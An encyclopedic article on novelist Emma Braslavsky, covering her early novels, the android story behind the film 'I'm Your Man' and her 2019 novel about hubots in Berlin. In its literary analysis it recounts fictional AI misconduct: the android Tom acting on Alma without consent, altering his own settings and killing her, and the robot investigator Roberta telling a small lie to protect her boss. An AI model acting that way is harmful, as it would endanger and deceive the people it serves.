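# Emma Braslavsky: the career of a German novelist and her fiction about humanoid robots

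## Education, early career and the first three novels

Emma Braslavsky is a German novelist, curator and writer of audio drama who lives in Berlin. She was born in 1971 in Erfurt, now the capital of the state of Thuringia and then a city in the German Democratic Republic (GDR). In 2019 she published two works of fiction about humanoid robots that companies build as partners for people. One, a crime novel set in a future Berlin, calls them "hubots". The other is a long story, "Ich bin dein Mensch" ("I am your human"), which the director Maria Schrader turned into the film "I'm Your Man" (2021). The film made Braslavsky known well beyond readers of German literary novels. When the jury chose her for the Thuringia Literary Prize in 2025, it described the story as known around the world (Literaturland Thüringen, *Thüringer Literaturpreis 2025 für Emma Braslavsky*, 2025).

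Braslavsky turned to robots late in her career. She had no engineering degree, and by 2019 she had written three novels on quite different subjects: the memories of expelled Germans, a family funeral, and a couple who want to improve the world but mostly use each other.

### From Erfurt to Berlin

The fullest account of her youth comes from the writer Bettina Baltschev, who gave the speech of praise at the prize ceremony in Erfurt. As a teenager Braslavsky acted at the Ti(c)k, a youth theatre that Renate Lichnok and Karl-Heinz Krause ran in a culture and leisure centre on the city's Moskauer Platz. She played Martha in Frank Wedekind's "Spring Awakening", danced at the National Theatre in Weimar and wrote her first stories with friends. Baltschev knows some of this at first hand, though she is hardly neutral. She grew up on the same square, saw the Wedekind production six or seven times and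 later joined the troupe.

In the early summer of 1989 Braslavsky, who was 17 by Baltschev's account, travelled to Hungary to cross the border to the West. Hungary had begun to take down its fence with Austria that May, half a year before the Berlin Wall fell. She got as far as the West German embassy in Vienna. She had lost her GDR identity card, so, Baltschev says, she could have invented herself from scratch. Braslavsky later called that moment, in a phrase Baltschev quotes, a "quantum-mechanical superposition in which I could have been anything". Baltschev thinks a writer could hardly wish for a better initiation. He may be right, but the departure itself is better established than the meaning either of them gives it, because this is a novelist's story about herself, retold by an admirer at a prize-giving 36 years later.

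In the decade that followed, Braslavsky studied or worked in Moscow, New York, Rome, Vietnam and Tel Aviv, and took a master's degree at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1999, according to *Emma Braslavsky*, a profile that the international literature festival in Berlin (ILB) published when she was a guest there in 2016. Baltschev adds Munich and journeys to Siberia and China, and lists her subjects as Russian, Italian and Southeast Asian studies. Neither source gives dates for the stays abroad, so it is hard to say which were for study and which for work.

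Suhrkamp's *Emma Braslavsky*, the author page of her present publisher, dates her work as a freelance author and curator from 1999, the year of her degree. The curating gets much less attention than the books. German Stories' *Emma Braslavsky*, a short profile on a literary website, covers it in one sentence, which states that she designs interdisciplinary exhibitions. Baltschev mentions in passing that she has also taught and has directed an online museum. Her work in art also includes a 2015 essay on Uri Katzenstein's work for a catalogue of the Tel Aviv Art Museum, with a title that includes the phrase "The Art of Enduring the Stupidity of Our Intelligence".

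Profiles of this kind are decent evidence for degrees, publication years and prizes, because other people keep records of those things and a festival that got them wrong would look careless. They are less reliable on motives. Publishers want to sell books, festivals want to fill seats and juries want to justify their choices, so they all write to present the author well, and a tidy explanation of how she became the writer she is helps with that. The ILB, for instance, traces her sense of paradox to a childhood in a state that was both a democratic republic and a dictatorship of the proletariat. Baltschev suggests that the stage may have given Braslavsky the courage to leave and that her travels are the source of the wide knowledge in her books, though she qualifies the first claim with "perhaps" and the second with "I believe". These explanations are plausible, but they would be just as plausible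 if Braslavsky had gone on to write historical romances, so they do little to explain why she wrote about robots.

### Two novels about memory

Her first novel, "Aus dem Sinn" ("Out of Mind"), was published by Claassen in Berlin. The bookseller Schweitzer lists *Aus dem Sinn* with a publication date of February 2007 and 368 pages. The story takes place in Erfurt in the late 1960s among Sudeten Germans, German speakers whom Czechoslovakia expelled after the Second World War. At the beginning, the clock of Erfurt cathedral explodes, and a physicist suggests that a brief shift in space and time may have caused it. The neighbourhood policeman is called Karlheinz Krause, nearly the name of the man who ran the Ti(c)k, and Baltschev doubts that this is a coincidence.

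The main character, Eduard, is a mathematician and clock mechanic. His mother, Ella, holds on to the lost homeland through scraps of paper, letters and old photographs, and tells guests about it. It goes badly when she tries this with Eduard's fiancée, Anna. Her family, also expellees, came from Lower Silesia, but Anna enjoys life and does not want to be a refugee for the rest of it.

Christopher Schliephake bases his reading on this quarrel in *Zeitgenössische Vertreibungsliteratur als Echolot von Erinnerung*, a scholarly essay on recent novels about the expulsion. He starts from an earlier scholar Louis Ferdinand Helbig's distinction between two German terms. "Vertriebenenliteratur", the literature of the expellees, consists largely of books that idealised the lost homeland and described the crimes against the Sudeten Germans in detail without connecting them to the Nazi years. "Vertreibungsliteratur",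 the literature of expulsion, became more common from the 1970s. Its writers look critically at what people choose to remember, what they leave out, and how they use their memories. Schliephake places "Aus dem Sinn" in the second group.

In one of Schliephake's examples, a Sudeten character looks down on the Silesians because they have come to terms with their expulsion. Another insists that Sudeten culture could exist only on its own territory and talks of soil and blood, which is Nazi vocabulary. A third defends that culture by citing sauerbraten and dumplings. The expulsion was a taboo subject in the GDR, so these people meet in secret and often deny in public that they are expellees. Remembering becomes both a protest against the official version of history and a way to keep old ideology alive. Schliephake reads Braslavsky as giving room to both without stereotyping the group. Some of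 her characters would rather put homeland and past out of their minds altogether, as in the title.

Schliephake compares the book with Reinhard Jirgl's "Die Unvollendeten" (2003), in which four women driven out of the town of Komotau never get free of what happened to them. Memories come to Jirgl's women unbidden, while Braslavsky's characters cultivate theirs with objects, recipes and meetings, and fight over who does it properly. Schliephake admires both novels, so his essay does not balance the praise in the profiles. But he had no commercial interest in the book, and he argues from quoted passages that a reader can look up and dispute.

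"Aus dem Sinn" won two prizes for first books in 2007, the Uwe Johnson Advancement Award and the Franz Tumler Literary Prize. The Humanistischer Verband Berlin-Brandenburg, a humanist association that now helps to award the Johnson prize, lists Braslavsky as the prize's second winner, after Arno Orzessek in 2005. It goes to debuts that have some link to the writing of Uwe Johnson, a novelist who had himself left the GDR, and a view of German history that goes beyond "simple truths". A novel about what Sudeten Germans in Erfurt could and could not say aloud suits that brief.

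The Tumler prize was new in 2007, and in Südtiroler Künstlerbund's *Franz-Tumler-Literaturpreis 2025* (2025), the brochure for its tenth edition, the organisers put Braslavsky first in their list of winners. It belongs to Laas, a village in South Tyrol, the largely German-speaking province in northern Italy. The provincial government described the procedure in Autonome Provinz Bozen's *Franz-Tumler-Literaturpreis für deutschsprachige Romane 2007*. Five jurors, among them critics, scholars and authors, each chose a first novel by a younger writer. The five writers then came to Laas and read in public, the jurors gave their opinions of the texts, and only after that did they vote. So Braslavsky won against four other debuts that someone on the jury had already backed. (The rules asked for novels published between March and June 2007, whereas Schweitzer has hers out in February. Either the bookseller's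 month is slightly off or the organisers did not mind.)

Suhrkamp and the ILB also mention a nomination for the Debut Prize of the Buddenbrookhaus, the museum in Lübeck devoted to Thomas Mann and his family. This is weaker support than the two wins have, since neither organisation helped award the prize, but there is no particular reason to doubt the nomination.

Her second novel, "Das Blaue vom Himmel über dem Atlantik", followed a year later, again with Claassen. The title plays on a German idiom in which promising someone the blue of the sky means promising them the moon. The novel takes place on a single day in 1982 in western Thuringia, when seven brothers and sisters bury their mother. The ILB calls it grotesque and describes "Aus dem Sinn" as a book about the gravitational force of memory and this one as a book about its weightlessness. In both, the ILB writes, Braslavsky explores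 how far memory and identity depend on each other. A novelist can ask the same question about a machine. The festival published its description in 2016, three years before the robot fiction, so that later work could not have influenced it, which makes it more useful than descriptions written after the film.

### "Agent Zukunft" and the 2016 novel

Between her second and third novels, Braslavsky wrote and produced "Agent Zukunft" ("Agent Future") with her brother, the musician Alexander Magerl. It is a series of audio comics, in effect feature-length radio plays. The ILB and German Stories date the series from 2010, while Goethe-Institut's *Emma Braslavsky*, a profile from the Israeli branch of Germany's cultural institute, gives 2011. The siblings probably started work in 2010 and released the first part in 2011, since the ILB's own list of her works gives parts one to four as published between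 2011 and 2013.

The series took its material from manifestos and treatises that nobody had ever put into practice. The ILB's English is a little awkward here, but it seems to mean that the siblings examined each scheme for its feasibility, profitability and potential for happiness. These are unusual tests for a utopia, especially profitability, but they suit a business that sells artificial partners very well. The series is closer to the subject of the 2019 books than anything else in her early career, including the two novels about memory. It shows that by 2013 she had a settled interest in plans for improving human life and in what such plans cost, but not that she was interested in robots as such. Around the time of her third novel, she also gave advice on how to improve the state of the world in the online magazine of Suhrkamp, which had become her publisher.

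Braslavsky's third novel, "Leben ist keine Art, mit einem Tier umzugehen" ("Life Is No Way to Treat an Animal" in Suhrkamp's English), appeared in 2016. Its main characters are a couple, Jo and Jivan. Jo is in her mid-thirties, and Suhrkamp describes her as a selfish pseudo-idealist. Jivan, about ten years older, is a self-righteous chauvinist with a gambling problem, and the 2025 jury adds that he passes himself off as a feminist. The story moves from Berlin to Argentina and then to an undiscovered island. Braslavsky reverses the usual disclaimer, stating that the story is true, that any resemblance to real people is intended, and that readers who recognise themselves may complain to God.

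The Goethe-Institut calls this novel dystopian and places it in an oppressive future, where people obsessed with optimising their lives use one another in the struggle for a better world. The ILB and the jury call it an adventure novel, and neither they nor Suhrkamp mention a future setting. If the Goethe-Institut is right, Braslavsky had moved into speculative fiction before she wrote about robots, and the change in 2019 was smaller than it looks from a list of her titles.

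These descriptions should not be counted as separate opinions, however. The Goethe-Institut also calls the book an adventure novel about the curse and blessing of being human, and a gripping story about the search for knowledge and truthfulness. The ILB has nearly the same sentence in English. One of them copied the other or, more likely, both copied the publisher. PEN America's *Emma Braslavsky*, a later profile from the American writers' association, says she writes about the meaning and future of humanity, a phrase the Goethe-Institut had already used. When several institutions agree about what a novel means, their descriptions may all come from one person, possibly someone in marketing.

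Press quotations need the same caution. On its page for her 2023 novel, *Earthling*, Suhrkamp quotes Nina Apin, who reviewed the 2016 book for the Berlin newspaper taz: "Absurd. Funny. As rich in detail as a Wes Anderson film." The praise is a real critic's opinion, but the publisher chose it to help sell a different book and would have left out anything Apin disliked.

Braslavsky spent eight years researching her third novel, according to the ILB, which means she began at about the time of her second book. She talked to climatologists, geneticists, embryologists, people who study anxiety and experts on international law, as well as yacht appraisers, specialists in building bunkers and Kabbalists (students of the Jewish mystical tradition). The festival says their knowledge forms the background of the novel, but does not name them or say what they told her. The yacht appraisers and legal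 experts may have helped because the story ends up on an undiscovered island, and the bunker specialists may have explained how people could prepare to survive a disaster.

Braslavsky was therefore in the habit of consulting specialists well before she wrote about machines. Geneticists and embryologists know a good deal about how living things are made and how people might interfere with the process, a subject related to the manufacture of partners. But the festival's list includes no roboticist or computer scientist, so she must have learned most of what she knew about robots elsewhere before writing the 2019 books.

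## The commissioned android story and its film

By autumn 2017, the television film departments of NDR and SWR, the public broadcasters for northern and south-western Germany, had asked Braslavsky and ten other novelists for filmable stories about the near future. The commission gave her a reason to write about robots, though she may already have had one. Two forewords to *2029*, the Suhrkamp anthology that came out of the project, describe it (Brandt, Granderath and Hattendorf, 2019). One is by Christian Granderath and Manfred Hattendorf, the heads of television film at NDR and SWR, and the other is by Stefan Brandt, director of the Futurium, a Berlin exhibition house devoted to the future.

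### What the broadcasters asked for

Granderath and Hattendorf thought German television had nearly stopped telling stories about the future. In the 1970s, directors such as Rainer Werner Fassbinder had made films about the future that were among the most remarkable on television, but prime-time stories were now set in the present or the past. They suspected that the reasons included cost, comparison with Hollywood, the German love of crime stories and editors' worry that viewers would not want a threatening future in their living rooms.

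Their editors therefore went to novelists instead of screenwriters, hoping for stories free of the rules that screenwriting schools teach. In the first conversations they mentioned the television films of the 1970s and three newer works as possible inspirations: "Ex Machina", a British film about a programmer who tests a female android; "Real Humans", a Swedish series about robots in homes and workplaces; and "Black Mirror", a British series about the dark side of new technology. Granderath and Hattendorf write that the novelists otherwise had complete freedom.

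That is a little generous. The editors also wanted a near and familiar future, a personal and emotional story, no apocalypse, and a conflict that a director could film without a Hollywood budget. An android that passes for a person suits these requirements well, because an actor can play it in ordinary clothes. Two of the three newer works are also about such androids. Braslavsky may already have had the idea, but Brandt remarks that a conspicuous number of the eleven stories are about artificial intelligence, so either the brief or the mood of the time led several writers to the same subject.

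(Gundi Doppelhammer remembers the procedure differently. Doppelhammer, in *Ich bin dein Mensch*, a discussion of the film for a church cinema series, has SWR calling on authors to submit stories, which sounds like an open competition. Granderath and Hattendorf say that their editors approached particular writers, and they ran the project.)

The list of inspirations may also explain the word "hubot". "Real Humans" ran from 2012 to 2014, and *Real Humans?* (2019), a scholarly article on the series, confirms that its humanoid robots are called hubots. *Äkta människor*, a page on the series by the Swedish literary agency Salomonsson Agency, gives the full form as "Human Robot (HUBOT)". Braslavsky used the same word for the same kind of machine a few years later, after editors had pointed her to the series. She could have seen it earlier or combined the two words herself. There is no statement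 from her about where she got the word, but the series is by far the most likely source.

The book began as two separate plans. In autumn 2017 Brandt met Jonathan Landgrebe, the head of Suhrkamp, to discuss a volume on the future by German writers. Granderath and Hattendorf had proposed a very similar book to Suhrkamp at almost the same time, under the working title "Near Future", and Landgrebe brought the three men together. Braslavsky's story opens the anthology and, at 70 pages, is longer than all but one of the other ten. Its length may be why PEN America calls it a novella, while most others call it a short story.

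When the book went to press, NDR and SWR were preparing films of three of its stories, those by Braslavsky, Dirk Kurbjuweit and Simon Urban. All three authors read at the launch on 24 October 2019, which Futurium's *2029* (2019) announced as a combined reading and exhibition tour.

### Alma and Tom in the story

Braslavsky subtitled the story "A Love Song" and prefaced it with two Hebrew derivations of the name Tom, from "te'om" (twin) and "tom" (innocence or naivety), followed by the title of Leonard Cohen's song "I'm Your Man". The first chapter heading is the song's opening, in which a man offers to do anything his lover asks. Readers therefore meet Tom as a double, an innocent and a servant before he speaks. His innocence matters later, because a naive machine can do great harm without intending to.

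Alma, an internationally known couples therapist, knows she should never have had Tom. The relationship puts her career at risk and, according to the narrator, "the future of love on this planet". She sees no need to worry as long as nobody finds out.

In the opening scene, Alma, a human woman, sits at a kitchen table answering comments on one of her profile pages, and Tom, an artificial man, wants her attention. He tells her that he likes her doll's eyes. He always tries compliments first when he wants to distract her. If they fail, he uses techniques from neuro-linguistic programming, a method of persuasion that its followers believe works through word choice and tone. He speaks slowly and quietly, with a roughened voice, and watches her neck for goose pimples. In his terms, he has transmitted information and needs a response.

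Alma also steers him. She constantly watches him from the corner of her eye, and she knows that if she rolls her shoulders back and sighs, he will massage her neck and then say something lyrical, because that is how he works. Up to this point the pair look well matched, and each uses known signals to operate the other.

Then Tom notices that Alma has a grey hair. It irritates him, so he pulls it out by the root and holds it in front of her nose. When she asks if it is grey, he corrects her, saying it is ghost white, and gives the colour's screen code, F8F8FF. Alma thinks that he sometimes overdoes the caring. The scene is funny, but Tom has used force to remove something small that bothered him about the woman he looks after, without asking her.

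Baltschev quoted a stranger scene in the speech of praise that Literaturland Thüringen printed in 2025. Alma dreams that she is a machine. She is standing at a mirror when a piece of skin comes away from her belly and reveals part of her control system, glittering like a star. Tom tells her that she is his human, and she repeats it in the words of the title, "I am your human." While she sleeps, Tom opens his eyes, goes into the settings of his new operating system and turns "alpha power" up to 100 per cent.

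Brandt reveals the ending in his foreword. Tom, whose makers programmed him entirely for care, cannot work out what Alma feels. Her behaviour causes a conflict in his system, which he resolves by killing her.

Brandt finds this dystopian but also, in a way, hopeful. He argues that even the most advanced machine lacks the last stage of human consciousness, the ability to know that one knows nothing and to live with it. Alma's behaviour does not translate into zeros and ones, and Tom's compulsion to find a solution ends in disaster. Brandt sees in this a plea for a future that leaves room for the ambiguity of human feeling.

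It is an odd kind of hope, since it involves Alma's death. Many people are also less patient than it implies. Plenty of human partners cannot bear what they do not understand in each other, and some become violent. Brandt himself quotes a quarrel in which, he says, Tom argues Alma into a corner. Tom tells her that he loves her even though she is not a hubot. She asks how he can love her, and what he feels at all. "You. Your story," he says, and adds that he is now part of her world. If Tom can beat an expert on love in an argument about being human, his understanding is less obviously the poorer one.

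A narrower version of Brandt's reading can survive this. Tom's answer is hardly an argument. Alma asks about a feeling and he replies with her name for it, which is close to the compliments he uses to distract her at the kitchen table. He may win quarrels for the same reason he gives good massages: he has learned what works on her. Such a machine could be very persuasive and still have no idea what to do when she stops making sense. But this is a weakness of Tom, a product designed to please and to solve problems. Brandt wants a conclusion about machine consciousness in general, and one fictional product is weak support for it, especially when that product has recently received new software.

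Brandt is more careful about whether anyone will ever build an android like Tom. He reports that Reinhold Popp, the futures researcher who wrote the anthology's afterword, considers it far from settled that intelligent androids will become likenesses of human beings or make humanity superfluous. Brandt agrees that the technology of 2019 made such fears look unrealistic, and he points out that people had imagined artificial humans since Pygmalion and the golem without coming close to making one. But he qualifies this by comparing the computing of 1989 with that of 2019 and wondering what the next 30 years might bring.

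These doubts apply more to Tom's body than to his conversation. Only four years after the anthology, Sieglinde Lemke's essay on love between humans and robots, *When Humans Connect With Post-Humans* (Lemke, 2023), cited Replika, a chat companion with no physical body, as a source of advice and emotional support for over ten million people.

### From the story to the film

Maria Schrader and her co-writer Jan Schomburg kept Alma, Tom and the question of what makes a person human, but changed most of the rest. The literary scholar Finja Zemke, who analyses the film at length in *Ich spiele hier Theater* (2025), notes that the screenplay differs substantially from the story, and Zemke's descriptions of the scenes support this.

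In the film, Alma works at the Pergamon Museum in Berlin rather than as a therapist. Her team is trying to show that people were already writing poetry and using metaphors in Sumerian cuneiform, one of the earliest scripts. Her superior sits on an ethics commission that must consider whether humanoid robots may marry, work and hold passports, and he asks her to live with one for three weeks and write a report. She is a sceptic, and she lives with the robot openly, whereas in the story she hides her forbidden lover.

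Tom's compliments are bad in both the story and the film. In the story he calls Alma's eyes unearthly, glassy, deep-blue spheres, and in the film he compares them to mountain lakes he would like to sink into. The manufacturer built him from Alma's brain scans and test answers and from the recorded traits, opinions and feelings of 17 million people, but at their first meeting he gets stuck mid-dance and keeps repeating "I am".

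Schrader and Schomburg also give Tom's name a new origin. As a girl, Alma was in love with a boy called Thomas, whom she met on holiday in the Danish village of Kongsmark, and the robot looks like a grown-up version of him. Zemke nevertheless uses Braslavsky's gloss on the name, "twin", to interpret the film. Drawing on Freud and the psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva, she reads Tom as the stranger inside Alma, who embodies her repressed wishes. Alma comes close to this reading when she calls him merely an outgrowth of her own self. Zemke leaves out Braslavsky's other gloss, innocence, which adds little to a reading based on mirroring. "Twin" fits the film well enough, since the name Thomas goes back to an Aramaic word for twin, but Schrader and Schomburg may never have thought of that.

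The film's biggest change is what happens when Tom acts on his own. In the story, his caring ends in a killing. In the film, Alma is drunk and in despair one night because another group is about to publish the same findings, and she wants to sleep with him and pretend that he is human. He refuses, puts her to bed and turns off the light. Zemke observes that androids in films usually become more threatening as they become more independent, whereas this one becomes more trustworthy.

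Lemke likewise sets the film's Tom apart from the tradition of robots that kill humans, which she traces to the play "R.U.R." and its Broadway production of 1922. She is right about the film, but Braslavsky's original story belongs to that tradition. Schrader and Schomburg changed the danger from a machine that cannot understand a woman to one that suits her too well. In her report, Alma advises against humanoids as spouses for this reason. She fears "a society of addicts", tired from having every need met, who would lose the ability to deal with ordinary people.

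After asking Tom to leave, Alma finds him in Kongsmark, where he has been waiting for her. She tells him that she used to close her eyes and long for Thomas, but was always alone when she opened them. Then she closes her eyes again and the film ends. kfw's *Ich bin dein Mensch* (2021), a guide to the film, says that viewers must decide for themselves whether the two have a future. Lemke counts them among the couples who do not live happily ever after, and Zemke thinks the relationship cannot take away Alma's loneliness. The guide's view is the safest, because the film ends before anyone could know. The story's ending is less open, because Alma is dead.

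German Films Quarterly credits Schrader and Schomburg with the screenplay of *I'm Your Man* and Braslavsky with the short story behind it. But Villa Aurora, the artists' residence in Los Angeles where Braslavsky was a fellow in 2024, lists her as co-author of screenplay drafts from 2018. Both can be true, since Schrader has said that an adaptation was already under way when she first heard of the story. Braslavsky probably worked on an early version before Schrader and Schomburg wrote their own. It is unclear how much of those drafts remains in the final screenplay.

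The film premiered in competition at the 2021 Berlin International Film Festival, where Maren Eggert won the Silver Bear for best leading performance for playing Alma. Some short profiles, such as the University of Erfurt's *Laureate 2024* (2024), credit the Silver Bear to the film instead. The festival's own page, *Ich bin dein Mensch*, also mentions a separate Silver Bear that Schrader had won earlier as an actress. Braslavsky's story was nominated in 2020 for the German Science Fiction Prize in the short story category.

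### Which robot text came first

Braslavsky published the novel first. The English sample of *The Night Was Pale, the Lights Were Twinkling* (2019) gives the novel's publication date as 12 August 2019, about ten weeks before the anthology's launch. It is much harder to establish whether she wrote the novel or the story first.

Some version of the story must have existed well before the novel came out, because the broadcasters had approached their authors by autumn 2017 and Villa Aurora's list dates the screenplay drafts to 2018. Villa Aurora nevertheless calls the story a "spin-off" of the novel. The jury of the 2025 Thuringia prize also puts the novel first, and says that Braslavsky then engaged thoroughly with artificial intelligence "once more" in the story. The jury most likely went by the publication dates.

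Villa Aurora's term "spin-off" deserves more weight, because residences usually write such pages from what the artist sends them. Braslavsky may have been working on the novel before the editors contacted her, and borrowed its world for the commission. Or "spin-off" may just be a handy label for a shorter text with the same kind of robots. Brandt's dates fit either explanation. He writes that the broadcasters brought texts by well-known authors to the project, but also that they had asked the authors for contributions, so in autumn 2017 Braslavsky could have had a finished story, a draft or only an invitation.

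The two texts are closely related. In the story, Alma has a wavy brunette shag haircut. Roberta, the robot investigator in the novel, has the same haircut in a passage that Baltschev quotes, and both characters examine their bodies in a mirror. Braslavsky surely had one text in mind when she wrote the other, but these similarities don't show which came first. Neither does the word "hubot". If the editors introduced her to "Real Humans", the novel's word for robots came from the commission, but if she had watched the series years earlier, the commission may not have influenced the novel at all. She probably worked on both texts at some point in 2017 and 2018, and only a dated manuscript or a plain statement from her could show which she began first.

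## The 2019 novel about artificial partners in Berlin

*Die Nacht war bleich, die Lichter blinkten* (Braslavsky, 2019) is set in a Berlin full of hubots, whereas the story is about a woman who hides one. Companies make the hubots to order, and nobody can tell them from real people. Loneliness seems close to disappearing, but suicides have risen tenfold and somebody has to pay for the funerals.

In the novel, the hubot manufacturer PersonalPartner has become a giant on the stock market, and its competitor Youbotlove advertises Berlin as the capital of a new way of love. The city's population has more than doubled in the five years since hubot dating sites took off. One rule bars people from dealing with a hubot if they have more than 0.5 per mille of alcohol in their blood. Each hubot exists for its owner, called its "attachment figure". When the owner leaves, the hubot becomes an "ex" without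 rights, and some men capture exes to sell them for parts. The English sample's technical name for a hubot is "arithmetic logic unit" (ALU), which in real computing is the part of a processor that does arithmetic and logic.

Suicide is legal in this Berlin, but it has become expensive. The police set up a special unit for it three years before the plot begins, after disastrous cuts to the regional budget. The dead must be buried within two weeks, and in 95 per cent of cases nobody comes forward to pay, so the bill goes to social services. Roberta Köhl, the first robot police investigator, has to track down relatives and get the money from them. Every squad will receive three investigators like her if she succeeds. She tells a colleague that if she fails, she will be taken apart and sold to the love industry or to makers of household robots.

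Suhrkamp's page on Braslavsky's novel attributes the suicides to hubots, which can simulate love but cannot take responsibility for the people they live with, so more and more people die of social alienation. The novel's dates don't fully fit this explanation, because the suicide rate has risen over ten years and the dating sites took off only five years ago. Perhaps companies sold hubots in other ways before that, or Berliners were already in trouble.

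The first victim doesn't fit the explanation well either. Gustav Appel has received a love letter every Saturday for two years. One night the postal drone Gert finds his letterbox taped shut and Appel lying motionless behind the window, among empty bottles and pills. Regulations forbid Gert to store or process the image, and its makers did not build it to understand such things. It knocks twice, prints a sticker for the letterbox and leaves the letter with the neighbours. Gert is a better example of a machine without responsibility than most of the hubots.

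### Lennard and Beata

The neighbours are Lennard, who is always broke, and Beata, his second-hand hubot. They met three months earlier, on a Friday night when he had forgotten to collect the keys to his new studio and had nowhere to sleep. Beata's last owner had moved in with a new lover and wanted someone to sublet the flat and take over Beata. When Lennard looked her in the eyes and said, "Here I am," she replied that the food had gone cold.

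Pedro, the man who ordered her, determined much of her behaviour. He wanted her to cook and clean, so she makes dinner on the evening Lennard wants to take her to a restaurant. Pedro had no need for affection, so he left out the programs for it. Lennard cannot afford the upgrade, so he trains her instead. After a month, she hugs him when he has massaged her shoulders, and he can rest his head on her chest. If he asks for a kiss, she touches his lips with hers. He knows this isn't a real kiss and is grateful for it.

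He sells his beloved canoe to pay for having Beata fitted with his identifier, which works rather like a pet's chip and a wedding ring combined. She now officially belongs to him and can miss him when he is out. Braslavsky makes it easy to see why he wants this. When he lost gym bags or got bad marks as a child, his mother gave him disappointed looks instead of the hug he wanted, whereas Beata cleans up after him without reproach.

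Mannai (2023) is harder on Lennard in *Androiden*, a St. Gallen master's thesis on gender in four recent novels about artificial people. Mannai regards the training as a series of intrusions. On this reading, Lennard disregards Beata's will, since affection is not among her scripts, and she cannot defend herself because she depends on him and could end up as scrap. The point about dependence is the stronger one, because Beata's wishes, as far as she has any, are largely Pedro's specifications, and Lennard may be overriding another man's order more than her will. Her dependence shows when she asks Lennard, "Am I still not right for you?", since she is in no position to ask whether he is right for her.

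After Lennard kills himself, the identifier that comforted him makes Beata grieve. Mannai recounts that Beata tells Roberta somebody only programmed these feelings into her, that she can't switch them off and that she wants Roberta to do it. Roberta later transfers Lennard's identifier to herself. The grief stops, and Beata treats her as the new Lennard. Lennard had paid for a machine that would miss him and then left it to grieve, which in this case reverses Suhrkamp's description of machines failing in their responsibility to people.

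### Roberta's three attempts at the world

Lennard's death becomes Roberta's first case. Intellabour, the start-up that made her, had struggled to prepare her for work. Its developers fed her all the data on the internet, which she calculated, connected and categorised. She first concluded that the world was a perverse playground for powerful cats and dogs, with humans as their slaves. The research department worked overtime, but after the second attempt she took the world for a trade fair about efficient killing and entertainment with corpses. After a third attempt and long nights of optimising her neural network, she finally set her priorities "as desired" and understood that human life was at the centre of universal history.

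Roberta's first two conclusions are wrong but reasonable, since anyone who knew people only from the internet would see many pampered pets and many murders. The developers wanted the third conclusion, and they kept adjusting her until she reached it. The narrator still uses the word "understand", as if Roberta had finally noticed a fact, but nothing in the passage suggests that this conclusion fits the data better than the first two.

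Roberta still lacks experience. On her first night out she goes to a bar called the Pink Elephant, where a drunk man named Karl kisses her hand. She has billions of records showing that this makes women laugh, but her sensors report only the composition and temperature of his saliva. She has sex with him because that is what happens in most such situations, and she gets a lot of data from it but no pleasure. Unlike Beata, who has too few programs, Roberta has a pattern for every occasion but no reason of her own to prefer one to another.

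Lars Seiffarth, the police chief, introduces her to a room of officers, 98 per cent of them men, and warns them that she will develop a personality by copying the people around her. Some of the officers have already joked that they have seen sexier machines.

### The visit to Cleo

In the French sample of Braslavsky's novel, Roberta asks Seiffarth why he ordered her as a woman when nearly everyone in the building is a man. He says that is the reason. He calls the choice "pure de-escalation", because the test would have failed before it began if he had turned up with a Terminator. Roberta objects that a woman's chances are worse in such a place, and he assures her that behind her female façade is a Superman. Mannai reasonably concludes that Seiffarth cares more about not intimidating his men than about whether Roberta can do her job.

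He assigns Roberta to Cleo Bruns, who asks whether she has to do it because she is the only woman there. Cleo tells Roberta that she earned her colleagues' respect through hard work, that she has no interest in a conspiracy of women, and that if there is trouble she will unplug Roberta like any other hubot on the street.

On the seventh day, Roberta visits Cleo, who is ill at home, and tells her that a man named Leonhard Fischer, who shares Lennard's surname, will pay for the funeral. Cleo hugs her. Roberta, the super-analyst, then misreads the photographs on the wall. She is sure they show Cleo's husband, but the man is her brother Thilo, who died of a genetic disease two years earlier. Cleo calls herself a ticking time bomb and has had her ovaries removed because of the disease. Roberta doesn't know what to say, so she calculates and calculates, and finally says that things exist even without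 a body. Cleo tells her she is talking nonsense.

Roberta also wants to know why Cleo calls hubots "fucking things". "But we love you," she protests, then switches to Lennard's voice and offers to be Cleo's man. Cleo laughs and says she has everything she needs. Roberta's love is odd because she treats Cleo as a customer who lacks something and offers herself as the product.

Next Roberta asks whether her makers made her a woman so that she would seem less threatening. Cleo asks who told her such rubbish, and whether it was Seiffarth. Roberta says no, although Seiffarth told her almost exactly that on her first morning at work. She may be protecting her boss, or she may have learned that a small lie keeps a conversation friendly. A few minutes earlier she said that she would have made a good mother, but when Cleo questioned this, she admitted that it was small talk and that she could just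 as well have said "a good screwdriver". A reader who takes "we love you" as sincere needs a reason to trust that line more than these.

When Roberta asks Cleo if she is a feminist, Cleo answers that she is a woman and that this has to be enough. Roberta says that she herself isn't even a woman. Cleo replies, "Fake it till you make it," and falls asleep. The advice fits Roberta's experience of womanhood so far, which consists of a compulsory bra, glasses she does not need and, in a scene Mannai describes, an order to fetch coffee for a committee although a male employee is sitting much nearer the door.

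As her battery runs down, Roberta sits beside the sleeping Cleo and decides that there is no systematic difference between humans and machines as long as both follow the same basic logical rules. But the people she has met in her police work do not follow those rules. A priest has lied to her, and she has asked Cleo what controls human beings, given how illogically they behave.

### Roberta's opinions and the author's

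That thought about humans and machines shouldn't be assumed to be Braslavsky's own view. The narration stays close to its characters, following Lennard in the first chapter and Roberta in nearly all the others. But Mannai shows that there is a separate narrator, who reports a conversation that takes place without Roberta and sometimes comments on events. Mannai also finds passages on suicide, kitsch, love and reproduction that are really short lectures presented as a character's thoughts. If she is right, some of Roberta's reflections belong more to the narrator than to Roberta, though not necessarily to the author.

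The day after her night at the Pink Elephant, Roberta works out a theory of the sexes while walking through the city. She thinks that nature gave women power through eroticism and birth, and that men felt so humiliated that they invented religion, civilisation and patriarchy to free themselves. Roberta has hardly any experience of life, and she takes her evidence from shop windows, advertisements and passers-by, though the passage is long and fluent and could pass for a manifesto if read on its own.

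She then tests the theory by buying red high heels, mirrored sunglasses and lipstick. Two men in a café invite her to a party and drive her to a dark workshop. She assumes they want sex, but they want to break her up for parts. She escapes easily, throws the shoes in a bin and decides that she has no use for such archaic games, since she could be Roberta with any sex. Braslavsky has the theory fail within a few pages, so it is poor evidence of her own views on men and women and better evidence that she enjoys watching a very well-informed mind jump to conclusions.

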